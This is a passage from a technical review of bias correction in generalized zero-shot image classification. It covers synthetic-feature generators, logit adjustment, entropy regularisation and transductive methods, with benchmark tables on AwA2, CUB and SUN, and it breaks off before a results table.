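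An offset makes the same kind of trade, but the methods in the rows without synthetic features didn't use one. Le Cacheux and colleagues doubled the average H on AwA2 with an offset alone, so much of the gain here probably comes from rebalancing. No offset can raise $A_{U\to U}$, the ceiling on unseen accuracy, but the synthetic features raised it from 59.9% to 68.2% for ALE on AwA and from 54.9% to 61.5% on CUB.

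### Why some bias remains

A classifier trained on synthetic features still favours seen classes, because the generator does not fully reproduce the true distribution of unseen classes. Thong and Snoek (2020) give this explanation in *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning The Seen and Unseen* and add an entropy term to the classifier's training to counter the bias. Chen and colleagues plotted features from AwA2 and found that synthetic features of unseen classes lay well away from the real ones, whereas training and test features of seen classes overlapped.

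Suppose a classifier separates horses from zebras using a single number. Real horses average 0 and synthetic zebras average 4, but real zebras average 1.6, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of horses and synthetic zebras in training, the best boundary is at 2, and the classifier recognises only 34% of real zebras. With seven times as many synthetic zebras as horses, the boundary moves to about 1.5. The classifier then recognises 53% of real zebras, but the share of horses it misclassifies as zebras rises from 2.3% to 6.5%.

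Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on AwA2. They compared using 588 synthetic examples per unseen class, which is the average number of real training pictures per seen class, with using 4,000. They also tested a much cruder source of examples, copies of a single typical point that a network predicts for each class.

| Source of examples | Number per unseen class | $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | H |
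|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point, copied | 588 | 67.9 | 17.1 | 71.6 | 27.6 |
| One point, copied | 4,000 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
| f-CLSWGAN-style generator | 588 | 68.7 | 20.9 | 83.2 | 33.5 |
| f-CLSWGAN-style generator | 4,000 | 68.3 | 57.7 | 71.0 | 63.7 |

Copying one point 4,000 times gave an H only 5.3 points below the generator's. The number of examples affected H far more than their variety did but hardly changed $A_{U\to U}$, so the extra examples worked mainly as a class prior. Going from 588 to 4,000 examples multiplies the weight of each unseen class by 6.8, which under label shift corresponds to an offset of $\ln 6.8$, or about 1.9.

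A generator can also carry the bias itself. DiffusionZSL uses a generator as the classifier. It reconstructs a test feature from each class description in turn and picks the class with the smallest error. Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) tested it on AwA2 in *ZeroDiff++*. It classified 76.4% of pictures from unseen classes correctly when only unseen classes were possible answers, but only 6.4% when seen classes were possible too.

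### Zero-Shot Logit Adjustment

If the number of synthetic examples acts as a prior, developers can set that prior directly. Chen and colleagues do this in the training loss. For an example of class $y$ with logits $z_k$, the loss is

$$L = \log\left[1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{w_k}{w_y} \exp(z_k - z_y)\right],$$

where the weights $w$ are much larger for seen classes than for unseen ones. On a synthetic zebra, the horse term counts heavily, so training has to push the zebra logit far above the horse logit. On a real horse, the zebra term counts for little, so training does little to push the zebra logit down. At test time the classifier uses the logits as they are, with this tilt towards unseen classes built in.

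With 10 synthetic examples per unseen class on AwA2, the class frequencies alone would give a seen-to-unseen ratio of about 59, but Chen and colleagues used a ratio of 1,000. The higher ratio compensates for synthetic examples that are misplaced and too similar to each other.

With those 10 examples per class, H rose from f-CLSWGAN's 63.7 to 72.8 on AwA2, from 61.3 to 68.7 on CUB and from 40.0 to 43.2 on SUN. Using 1,000 examples per class lowered the best H on AwA2 to 69.7, probably because the classifier then fits the misplaced examples more closely.

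Part of the improvement came from the classifier, because Chen and colleagues also replaced the softmax classifier with one that computes a typical point for each class from its description. On AwA2, the new loss raised the softmax classifier's H from 63.7 to 67.3, but only with many synthetic examples. With 10 per class, H was 54.1, because the classifier had to learn each unseen class from those 10 alone. The description-based classifier also learns from real pictures how descriptions relate to features, so it needs the synthetic examples mainly to balance the seen and unseen classes.

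*Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) supports the finding that a few examples can be enough. It reports an H of 74.2 on AwA2 with 90 synthetic features per class and 69.1 on CUB with 10.

### Other generators and richer descriptions

Most researchers have worked on the generator instead. *Multi-modal Cycle-consistent Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) extends f-CLSWGAN by requiring that a synthetic feature can be turned back into the description it came from. This system, Cycle-CLSWGAN, penalises features that lose information about their class.

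Other systems use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). An encoder compresses a real feature into a short random code, and a decoder rebuilds the feature from the code and the class description. After training, the decoder can generate new features. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a VAE with 4,000 examples per class reached an H of 62.9 on AwA2, almost the same as the adversarial generator's score. A popular hybrid, f-VAEGAN, combines the VAE with an adversarial generator.

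*Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (Hou, Sun and Fan, 2026) trains the generator using the log-probability that a fixed classifier gives the intended class as a reward. f-CLSWGAN's classification loss already used this quantity, but the new system weights each example by how far its reward differs from the recent average. It also pulls synthetic features of seen classes towards the average real feature of their class. Hou and colleagues report a 4.7% gain over earlier methods.

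None of this helps much if the description is misleading. In *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that one attribute list has to cover both black-and-white and orange collies, and that classes with nearly identical lists can look very different. On CUB, the similarities between classes in the synthetic features had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those in the attributes, so the generator largely reproduced the errors in the attributes.

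AAVS varies the attributes within each class and learns from the seen classes how to adjust class descriptions so that their similarity better matches visual similarity. Together, these changes raised H from 65.4 to 83.5 on AwA2, from 72.3 to 77.4 on CUB and from 53.5 to 56.3 on SUN.

### ZeroDiff++ and its use of test pictures

Ye and colleagues argue that generators learn *spurious* links between features and descriptions, which hold for the training pictures but not for new ones. To measure this, they compare the critic's average score on training pictures with its average score on new pictures. In f-VAEGAN, the difference grew during training, even for new pictures of seen classes, and was larger with fewer training pictures. This is good evidence that the critic overfitted the seen classes by memorising its training pictures, but for unseen classes a difference could also arise simply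 because the classes are new.

ZeroDiff++ changes the training in three ways:

- It adds varying amounts of noise to real features and trains the generator to recover the clean ones, as diffusion models do. This turns each picture into many training examples.
- It gives the generator a second set of features for each picture, from a network whose features differ more within a class. They separate red foxes from white ones, which share one attribute list.
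- It uses three critics, which check the output against the description, the noising process and the second set of features, and trains them to agree.

Two further steps use unlabelled test pictures. An initial classifier predicts the class of each picture, and the generator is trained to reconstruct the picture's features from a noisy version of them and the description of the predicted class. ZeroDiff++ then makes its synthetic examples the same way, adding noise to real test features and removing it, instead of starting from pure noise.

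These are the values of H as Ye and colleagues added the components:

| Version | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.5 | 79.7 | 56.9 |
| With the three training changes | 76.9 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Also adapting the generator to test pictures | 78.7 | 80.7 | 60.6 |
| Also making examples from test pictures, without adapting | 84.4 | 80.9 | 65.3 |
| With both test-picture steps | 90.6 | 81.0 | 66.1 |
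| Also giving the classifier the second set of features | 92.3 | 85.0 | 69.6 |

On AwA2 and SUN, the largest gain comes from the test pictures. Another experiment shows how much information they supply. When noise completely replaced a test picture's main features, H on AwA2 was 91.3 if the generator received the real second set of features for that picture, and 72.5 if it received a synthetic set.

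ZeroDiff++ is therefore a transductive method, and its scores cannot be compared with those of inductive methods. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the pictures in these two steps all show unseen classes, and the initial classifier chooses only among those classes. Somebody would have to separate these pictures from those of seen classes beforehand, which is much of the difficulty in generalized zero-shot learning.

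The same caution applies to the results with little training data, because ZeroDiff++ still had the test pictures. With 10% of the training pictures, its H on AwA2 was 92.0, compared with 35.7 for f-CLSWGAN. ZeroDiff, an earlier version without the test-picture steps, is a fairer comparison and reached 77.0.

### Where the standard benchmarks stand

The table below gives H for some of the main systems. SAGE, from 2026, compares pictures with descriptions directly and generates no examples.

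| Method | Uses test pictures | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-CLSWGAN, original features | no | 63.7 | 61.3 | 40.0 |
| f-CLSWGAN, fine-tuned features | no | 66.9 | 79.7 | 59.5 |
| SAGE | no | 82.4 | 76.3 | 57.4 |
| AAVS | no | 83.5 | 77.4 | 56.3 |
| ZeroDiff | no | 81.4 | 81.6 | 59.8 |
| ZeroDiff++ | yes | 92.3 | 85.4 | 69.6 |

ZeroDiff++ scores highest on all three datasets in the comparison by Ye and colleagues. Among methods that use no test pictures, the best scores in their tables and in those of Pu and colleagues are 83.5 on AwA2 (AAVS), 81.6 on CUB (ZeroDiff) and 61.2 on SUN (DFCAFlow, a generator from 2023).

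Much of the progress on CUB and SUN comes from better image features. f-CLSWGAN scored higher than AAVS on both datasets when Ye and colleagues reran it on features from a network they had fine-tuned. Features also make the AwA2 result harder to interpret, because AAVS uses DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. The Proposed Split does not guarantee that those pictures excluded the unseen animals.

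SAGE gets high scores without synthetic examples. Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026) also do without them in *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*. Their system, FLPN, learns from logical rules, such as "a tiger is a feline", and they report state-of-the-art results on AwA2 and SUN.

On AwA2, AAVS shows little of the original bias. Adding the seen classes to the possible answers lowers its accuracy on unseen classes only from 85.4% to 82.1%, whereas ConSE lost nearly all of its accuracy on them. On SUN, the same change lowers AAVS's accuracy on unseen classes from 75.8% to 58.9%. But its accuracy on SUN's seen classes is even lower, at 54.0%, so the main problem there is probably telling 717 kinds of scene apart.

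## Entropy regularisation: two methods that push in opposite directions

An offset corrects a classifier's scores after training, and synthetic examples change its training data. *Entropy regularisation* instead changes the *loss*, the number that training minimises. It adds a term that depends on the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so that training makes the classifier more or less certain about a chosen group of classes.

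Two methods of this kind raised H on standard datasets, although they train the classifier in opposite ways. Given a picture of a horse, a seen class, the Deep Calibration Network (DCN) of Liu and colleagues learns to concentrate probability on the unseen class the picture most resembles, while the bias-aware learner of Thong and Snoek learns to spread probability across the unseen classes.

### The Deep Calibration Network lowers entropy

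DCN scores each class by the similarity between a picture and the class description. During training it turns these scores into two separate sets of probabilities, one over the seen classes $S$ and one over the unseen classes $U$:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(f_c(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in S} \exp(f_k(x)/\tau)}, \qquad q_c = \frac{\exp(f_c(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in U} \exp(f_k(x)/\tau)}.$$

All training pictures show seen classes. For pictures $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, the loss is

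$$-\sum_n \ln p_{y_n}(x_n) + \lambda \sum_n h(q(x_n)) + \mu\,\Omega, \qquad h(q) = -\sum_{c \in U} q_c \ln q_c.$$

The first term is the usual *cross-entropy*, which is small when the correct seen class has a high probability. The second is the entropy over the unseen classes, and $\Omega$ penalises large weights.

Suppose the unseen classes are zebra, whale and bat. If a horse picture had to go to one of them, zebra would be the sensible choice, so Liu and colleagues want $q$ to favour zebra rather than give each class a third. Without the entropy term, training never uses the unseen descriptions, and nothing determines where the network places them among the pictures. To lower the entropy, the network has to move some of these descriptions closer to the horse pictures and others further away. Liu and colleagues expect this to do little harm to seen classes, because the network can put nearly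 all of $q$ on zebra and still classify the picture as a horse.

However, the loss never compares a seen class with an unseen one. If the score of every unseen class rose by 5, neither $p$ nor $q$ would change, but the classifier would assign far more pictures to unseen classes at test time. The entropy term can therefore reduce the bias only indirectly, by changing the networks that produce all the scores.

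The term also contains no information about which unseen class is the right one. Its slope with respect to a class's score is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial f_c} = -\frac{q_c(\ln q_c + h)}{\tau}.$$

If zebra, whale and bat have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the slope is negative for zebra and positive for the others, so a training step raises the zebra score and lowers the other two. If bat had the highest probability, the same step would raise the bat score.

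### What the entropy term added

Liu and colleagues trained DCN with and without the entropy term and tested it on the Proposed Split. These are the accuracies in per cent, with every class as a possible answer:

| Dataset | Unseen, without | Unseen, with | Seen, without | Seen, with | H, without | H, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA | 17.2 | 25.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 28.6 | 39.1 |
| aPY | 8.4 | 14.2 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
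| CUB | 25.9 | 28.4 | 65.8 | 60.7 | 37.2 | 38.7 |
| SUN | 23.9 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 29.1 | 30.2 |

On AwA, the term raised unseen accuracy by 8.3 points with almost no loss of seen accuracy, and on aPY both accuracies rose. An offset can't raise both, because lowering the scores of seen classes can only reduce accuracy on their pictures. On CUB, though, the term raised unseen accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered seen accuracy by 5.1. The gains were large on the two datasets with 10 and 12 unseen classes and small on those with 50 and 72.

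Most of the bias remained even on AwA. Without the entropy term, DCN classified 65.2% of the unseen animals correctly when it could choose only among unseen classes. Adding the seen classes as options lowered its accuracy by 48 points, and the entropy term recovered about a sixth of that loss. A plain offset usually helps more. With an offset, the eight older methods that Le Cacheux and colleagues tested averaged a higher H than DCN on aPY, CUB and the animal classes, but not on SUN.

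### Telling the network which unseen class to favour

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pseudo Distribution on Unseen Classes for Generalized Zero Shot Learning*, put the same entropy term into a different network. DCN compares pictures and descriptions in a low-dimensional space, where a few unseen descriptions can become the nearest neighbours of many pictures. Zhang and colleagues instead mapped the descriptions into the larger space of picture features. H rose to 52.2 on AwA, compared with DCN's 39.1. They didn't report a version of their network without any term for the unseen classes, so we can't tell how much the entropy term contributed.

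They also tested a remedy for the term's lack of guidance. Entropy is the cross-entropy between a set of probabilities and itself, so lowering it amounts to training the network on its own guesses. Zhang and colleagues replaced those guesses with targets based on how similar the picture's class is to each unseen class. In one version, every unseen class gets a weight according to its similarity. In the other, the most similar unseen class gets all the weight, so that every horse picture has "zebra" as its target among the unseen classes. These are the values of H:

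| Term for the unseen classes | SUN | CUB | AwA | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 33.6 | 42.6 | 52.2 | 31.3 |
| Similarity to every unseen class | 34.3 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 32.4 |
| Most similar unseen class only | 36.8 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 33.7 |

The similarity targets did better on all four datasets, which supports the criticism that entropy alone leaves the choice of class to chance. The best version is also the most certain, so it keeps the low entropy that Liu and colleagues wanted while indicating which class to favour.

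### A temperature that sharpens

Liu and colleagues' explanation of temperature doesn't match their setting. They say that deep networks are overconfident about seen classes and that a temperature above 1 softens the probabilities. But they compare the ordinary temperature of 1 with 0.3, which sharpens any given set of scores.

In their histograms for unseen animals, the network with a temperature of 1 nevertheless produces the more extreme probabilities. This can happen because they apply the temperature during training, so the two networks learn different scores. To make the right class 99 times as probable as a rival, a network needs a score gap of 4.6 at a temperature of 1, but only 1.4 at 0.3. A low temperature may therefore keep score gaps small, but that doesn't fully explain the histograms, because the smaller gap at 0.3 gives the same ratio of probabilities.

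A conference reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues raised the related objection that lowering entropy makes predictions more confident, although the paper's aim was to reduce overconfidence. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the reply. Lowering entropy and reducing overconfidence can be compatible if the network is overconfident about seen classes and too uncertain about unseen ones, which is how the published version describes the problem.

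The temperature had little effect on the bias. Changing it without the entropy term raised H by 2 points on CUB (from 35.2 to 37.2), by less than half a point on SUN and aPY, and not at all on AwA.

Thong and Snoek say they want to concentrate the probabilities, and they use a temperature of 0.05. Their scores are cosines, which differ by 2 at most. Suppose the right class scores 0.3 higher than each of the other 39 seen classes in AwA. Its probability is then 3% at a temperature of 1 and 91% at 0.05. With a temperature of 1 in both training and testing, H on AwA was 43.3% lower.

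Training at a temperature of 1 and testing at 0.05 still lowered it by 25.6%. Temperature alone doesn't change the order of the classes, but the test temperature probably matters because Thong and Snoek also subtract an offset from the probabilities of the seen classes at test time, and the temperature changes how far apart those probabilities are.

### The bias-aware learner raises entropy

The bias-aware learner maps a picture's features to a point in the space of class descriptions and scores each class by the cosine between that point and the class's description. It trains on real features of seen classes and on synthetic features of unseen ones, which come from a generator such as f-CLSWGAN. A single softmax covers all the classes. Thong and Snoek then define two entropies, one for each group:

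$$h_S(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} p_c \ln p_c, \qquad h_U(x) = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{c \in U} p_c \ln p_c.$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability in the joint softmax, and $|S|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of seen and unseen classes. With a bar for the average over the real or the synthetic training examples, the two extra terms are

$$R_S = \left[m + \bar{h}_S^{\,real} - \bar{h}_S^{\,syn}\right]_+, \qquad R_U = \left[m + \bar{h}_U^{\,syn} - \bar{h}_U^{\,real}\right]_+.$$

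The bracket $[v]_+$ equals $v$ when $v$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.2. The full loss is

$$L_{CE} + \lambda(R_S + R_U),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on real and synthetic examples together. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 on AwA and 0.1 on the other datasets.

$R_S$ is meant to make the classifier certain among the seen classes when it gets a horse, and uncertain among them when it gets a synthetic zebra. $R_U$ is meant to produce low entropy among the unseen classes for the zebra and high entropy among them for the horse. Only this last requirement conflicts with DCN.

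### One picture under both methods

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a horse probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03 for three seen classes and 0.01 for each of two unseen classes. A training step could change the two unseen probabilities to 0.019 and 0.001 and leave the rest unchanged. DCN rescales the unseen probabilities to sum to one, so they would go from 0.50 and 0.50 before the step to 0.95 and 0.05 after it. Another step could raise both unseen probabilities to 0.03 and lower the top seen class to 0.86.

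| Unseen-class probabilities | DCN's entropy | Bias-aware learner's $h_U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.046 |
| 0.019 and 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.105 |

The first step lowers DCN's loss, because its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20. It very slightly raises the loss of the bias-aware learner, which is trained to keep $h_U$ high for seen pictures. The second step leaves DCN's entropy unchanged and more than doubles $h_U$.

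DCN's entropy depends only on how the unseen classes share their probability, while Thong and Snoek's depends mostly on how much probability those classes have in total, because Thong and Snoek don't rescale the probabilities within the group. Raising $h_U$ on horse pictures therefore mainly moves probability from the seen classes to the unseen ones, much like a small offset built into training.

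Both terms can reduce the bias, even though they push entropy in opposite directions on the same picture, because the two methods start from different problems. DCN has no examples of the unseen classes and adjusts their descriptions during training, so it needs something to spread those descriptions among the pictures. The bias-aware learner keeps the descriptions fixed and has labelled synthetic examples to show which unseen class is which. But with its joint softmax, unlike in DCN, the cross-entropy on every real horse pushes the zebra probability down. Raising $h_U$ works against that pressure.

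### A margin that training can't reach

The margin is meant to switch a term off once the two average entropies are at least 0.2 apart. If the code follows the printed formulas, this almost never happens. The sum in $h_S$ is largest when all the probability is spread evenly over the seen classes. It then equals $\ln|S|$, so $h_S$ can't exceed $\ln|S|/|S|$, and the same holds for $h_U$. This gives the following ceilings for the four datasets that Thong and Snoek used, including Oxford Flowers (FLO), which has 82 seen and 20 unseen kinds of flower:

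| Dataset | Seen classes | Highest possible $h_S$ | Unseen classes | Highest possible $h_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA | 40 | 0.092 | 10 | 0.230 |
| FLO | 82 | 0.054 | 20 | 0.150 |
| CUB | 150 | 0.033 | 50 | 0.078 |
| SUN | 645 | 0.010 | 72 | 0.059 |

Entropies are never negative, so the difference between two average entropies can't exceed the ceiling either. Only $h_U$ on AwA could reach a difference of 0.2, and only if the classifier assigned pictures of seen animals an average of at least 79% probability of being unseen animals, which the cross-entropy heavily penalises.

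The brackets therefore stay positive throughout training, so the margin only adds a constant to the loss. The terms still push the entropies apart as far as the rest of the loss allows, whatever the value of $m$.

Dividing by the number of classes also weakens the terms on datasets with many classes. With $\lambda$ included, the weight on the undivided entropy of the unseen classes is 0.05 on AwA and 0.0014 on SUN, which is 36 times smaller. For the seen classes, the weight is about 80 times smaller on SUN than on AwA.

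*Prototypical Model with Novel Information-theoretic Loss Function for Generalized Zero Shot Learning* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by dividing each entropy by the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes. The largest possible value is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for every dataset, so a single margin has a similar meaning across them.

### One direction alone, and the weak result on SUN

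Thong and Snoek tested the two entropy terms separately and together, using synthetic features from Cycle-CLSWGAN. Compared with using no entropy term, either term alone raised H very little or lowered it, while using both raised it on all four datasets.

They explain that a term in one direction forces the model to compensate in the other. The formulas suggest that $R_U$ shifts the classifier towards unseen classes by raising their small probabilities on real horses, and that $R_S$ shifts it back towards seen classes by raising their small probabilities on synthetic zebras. Together, the two terms could make the classifier less extreme without favouring either group.

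The full results show that the entropy terms were only part of the method. The version without synthetic features has no entropy terms, since these need examples of both groups:

| Synthetic features | AwA | FLO | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no entropy terms | 61.9 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 34.7 |
| f-CLSWGAN | 62.5 | 63.0 | 50.3 | 35.7 |
| Cycle-CLSWGAN | 65.0 | 74.2 | 57.8 | 37.8 |

On AwA, the version without entropy terms was already within about three points of the best result. That version had the low temperature and the offset, while DCN, which used no offset, reached only 39.1. The jump on CUB in the last row is also hard to interpret, because the class descriptions changed from attribute lists to sentences at the same time.

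Compared with other methods, the method did worst on SUN. With f-CLSWGAN features it scored 35.7, below the 39.4 of a plain softmax classifier trained on features from the same generator. Thong and Snoek argue that SUN has less bias to correct. They estimate a dataset's bias by averaging the cosine similarity between every seen and every unseen class description, reasoning that similar descriptions are easier to confuse. The average is lowest on SUN and 1.6 times as high on FLO.

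Other results fit this explanation. SUN gained the least of the four datasets on which Le Cacheux and colleagues tested an offset, and DCN's entropy term also helped least on SUN. But the bias-aware learner divides its entropy term by the number of classes, which makes the term far weaker on SUN than on AwA and could explain part of the poor result. A test with equally strong terms on every dataset would separate the two explanations.

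Average similarity is a crude measure. Whether a classifier confuses an unseen scene with a seen one depends on the few seen scenes most like it, and with 645 seen classes there may well be a close match even when the average is low. Attributes that nearly all classes share would also raise the average without making any two classes harder to tell apart.

Thong and Snoek give more evidence for the measure. Sentences describing the birds in CUB are less similar between seen and unseen classes than attribute lists are. Using sentences for both groups raised H from 48.5 to 50.3, and a model trained on attribute lists improved to 49.7 when they estimated the unseen birds' attributes from sentences. This fits the idea that less similar descriptions mean less bias, but sentences may also contain more information about the birds.

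### Low entropy, with a lower limit

Ji and colleagues combine the two directions. Like Liu and colleagues, they lower the entropy over the unseen classes for a picture from a seen class. They also require that entropy to stay above the picture's entropy over the seen classes, because a horse picture should leave more doubt about which unseen animal it resembles than about whether it shows a horse.

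In a test on AwA without this second requirement, some pictures from seen classes had lower entropy over the unseen classes than over the seen ones, or about the same. Ji and colleagues think these pictures are the most likely to be misclassified as an unseen class. With the requirement, the entropy was higher over the unseen classes.

A network could lower the entropy in DCN's term by assigning every training picture to the same unseen class with full confidence. To prevent this, Ji and colleagues also reward a high entropy of the *average* probabilities over all pictures. If the network assigns a horse picture and a dolphin picture to zebra, the average is 1 for zebra and 0 for whale, with an entropy of 0. If it assigns the dolphin to whale instead, the average is one half each, with an entropy of 0.69, although each prediction is as certain as before.

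Ji and colleagues report improvements of 21% to 64% over DCN. Their system also compares pictures and descriptions in the space of picture features, as Zhang and colleagues do, and adds a term to preserve the similarities between classes, so the entropy terms account for only some of the gain.

### Entropy as a test at prediction time

Entropy can also help a classifier that has overcorrected. *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Calibration for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) first trains a general classifier on all classes, with 200 examples per seen class and 400 synthetic examples per unseen class. On aPY, this classifier correctly labelled only 49.2% of the pictures of seen classes, compared with 91% for a classifier trained on the seen classes alone. The general classifier was assigning many pictures of seen classes to unseen ones.

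Their correction sends a picture to the classifier for seen classes if the general classifier's probabilities have an entropy below a threshold. Otherwise the general classifier's answer stands. This relies on the entropy being lower for pictures from classes with real training examples. On aPY, a large share of the pictures of seen classes fell below the threshold, but very few pictures of unseen classes did.

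On aPY, the correction raised seen accuracy from 49.2% to 62.7% and H from 41.0 to 44.9, while unseen accuracy hardly changed (from 35.1% to 35.0%). Accuracy on zebra, a seen class in aPY, rose from 0% to 90.2%. On FLO, where the general classifier's seen accuracy was already 77.5%, H rose only from 63.8 to 64.1.

This method can't reduce seen-class bias, because it only moves pictures towards seen classes. It is useful after another correction, such as adding many synthetic examples, has gone too far. The results were very sensitive to the threshold. The best value was 2.78 on aPY and 2.25 on FLO, so developers would have to tune it for each dataset.

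### Retests and successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods more often push towards the unseen classes directly. *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) uses a "self-calibration" loss on pictures of seen classes. The loss adds 1 to the score of every unseen class, subtracts 1 from the score of every seen class, takes the softmax over all classes, and sums the negative logarithms of the unseen-class probabilities.

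This sum is smallest when the unseen classes have all the probability and share it equally, so the loss pushes in the same direction as the bias-aware learner. In the earlier example, changing the unseen probabilities from 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.019 and 0.001 raises the sum by 1.66 but lowers $h_U$ by only 0.005, so this loss penalises an uneven split far more strongly.

*Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Point Cloud Segmentation with Evidence-Based Dynamic Calibration* (2025) combines a training term with an offset applied at test time. The task is to assign a class to each point in a three-dimensional scan. The training term lowers the model's estimated uncertainty on seen classes and raises it on unseen ones. The offset is larger for points whose uncertainty is higher relative to an average for unseen classes, whereas the 2016 rule subtracts the same constant in every case.

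DCN uses separate softmaxes only in training, and predicts by comparing the raw scores of all classes. In CAST, Heyden and colleagues apply separate softmaxes at prediction time, so the separation directly affects which class is chosen, without an extra training term.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) retests entropy regularisation on a larger scale, under domain shift rather than with new classes. The study trained 420 models on eight tasks, including photographs of animals, chest X-rays and mammograms. One training loss raised the entropy over all classes. Another used *label smoothing*, which gives the correct class a target slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over all the classes.

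They measured *calibration*. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Models trained with both techniques had the lowest calibration error on shifted pictures in seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their error was half that of models trained the ordinary way. Neither technique alone did well as consistently.

Raising the entropy over all classes made the models less confident, but accuracy was about the same with every loss. An entropy term can change the balance between seen and unseen classes only if it treats the two groups differently, as the terms in DCN and the bias-aware learner do.

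The benefit was limited even for calibration. When Roschewitz and colleagues adjusted the probabilities after training, such as by using a temperature tuned on separate pictures, no special training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Improvements on shifted pictures often came with worse calibration on pictures like those in the training data.

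## Training with unlabelled images of the unseen classes

Even when nobody has labelled pictures of a new class, unlabelled ones may be easy to get. A wildlife camera, for example, can take thousands of photographs before anyone sorts them. Transductive methods train on these unlabelled pictures as well as on labelled pictures of the seen classes and descriptions of all classes.

Early methods of this kind used the unlabelled images to help tell the unseen classes apart. Quasi-Fully Supervised Learning (QFSL), from 2018, used them to reduce bias towards the seen classes. Classifiers often both confuse unseen classes with one another and favour seen ones, but correcting one problem doesn't always correct the other.

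### Projection domain shift

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues named this problem *projection domain shift* in *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning* (2015). It occurs when a function fitted to seen classes misplaces pictures of unseen ones. In the older split of AwA, zebra is a seen class and pig is an unseen one. Both have the attribute "has tail", but a pig's tail looks nothing like a zebra's. When Fu and colleagues plotted the estimated attributes, the zebra pictures lay near the zebra description, but the pig pictures lay far from the pig description.

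Suppose the only attributes are a tail and hooves, so that pig is (1, 1) and chimpanzee, another unseen class, is (0, 0). If the function returns (0.2, 0.6) for a picture of a pig, the squared distance is 0.80 to pig and 0.40 to chimpanzee, so the classifier labels the picture "chimpanzee". This mistake would happen even if only unseen classes were possible answers, so no offset could correct it.

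Projection domain shift therefore lowers $A_{U\to U}$, and seen-class bias lowers accuracy further, to $A_{U\to T}$, when the seen classes are added to the candidate labels. The shift can also contribute to this second drop, because an image projected to the wrong place may land near the description of a seen class.

### A shared space and label propagation

Fu and colleagues corrected the shift with unlabelled pictures of the unseen classes, in four steps:

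1. They train functions on the seen classes that estimate a picture's attributes and its class's word vector. Applied to the unlabelled pictures, these give three versions of each picture: its image features, its estimated attributes and its estimated word vector.
2. They fit a linear map for each version, so that the three versions of a picture land close together in a shared space. The image features come directly from the picture, so the shift doesn't affect them, and aligning the other two versions with them should reduce the error.
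3. They place the descriptions of the unseen classes in the same space.
4. They connect similar pictures and descriptions in a graph and let the class labels spread from the descriptions along the connections.

The maps $W^i$ in the second step minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert \Phi^i W^i - \Phi^j W^j \rVert^2,$$

where each row of $\Phi^i$ is one picture in version $i$. Further constraints stop the maps from shrinking everything to zero.

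The last step, *label propagation*, helps because one description can't represent all the ways a class can look. A pig picture far from the pig description can still get the right label if a chain of similar pictures connects it to the description.

The table shows accuracy when the only possible answers are unseen classes. DAP uses no unlabelled images, and PST spreads labels through a graph without first building a shared space.

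| Method | AwA, hand-designed features | AwA, features from one network | AwA, features from two networks | CUB, features from one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 38.4–41.4 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 |
| PST | 42.7 | 54.1 | 62.9 | 38.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | 49.0 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 47.9 |

The networks had trained on ImageNet, which contains many of the "unseen" animals in the older split, so the highest figures are probably too optimistic. Hand-designed features don't have that problem, and the method still beat DAP by at least 7 points when using them. Some of the gain may come from the word vectors, since DAP uses only attributes. But in a separate test, the shared space improved accuracy even without label propagation, and label propagation helped more when used with the shared space.

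Fu and colleagues didn't test the method with seen classes as possible answers, and called combining the two kinds of class an open challenge.

### Correcting the shift does not always remove the bias

Xian and colleagues tested three transductive methods with only unseen classes as possible answers, and again with seen classes included. With only unseen classes, unlabelled images raised GFZSL's accuracy on AwA2 from 63.8% to 78.6% and helped ALE in almost every case. But when seen classes were included, the transductive version of ALE did no better than the ordinary one on any dataset.

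Another method corrected the shift, which also removed much of the bias. In *Transductive Zero-Shot Learning with Visual Structure Constraint*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2019) first train a network to predict the centre of a class's pictures from the class's description, using the seen classes, whose true centres they know. They then group the unlabelled pictures into clusters, one per unseen class, and train the network to place its predicted centres for the unseen classes on the cluster centres.

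If each prediction simply moved towards its nearest cluster, two classes could end up on the same one. Wan and colleagues therefore also tried matching classes to clusters one to one, and a softer matching that tolerates imprecise clusters. The softer version, WDVSc, worked best:

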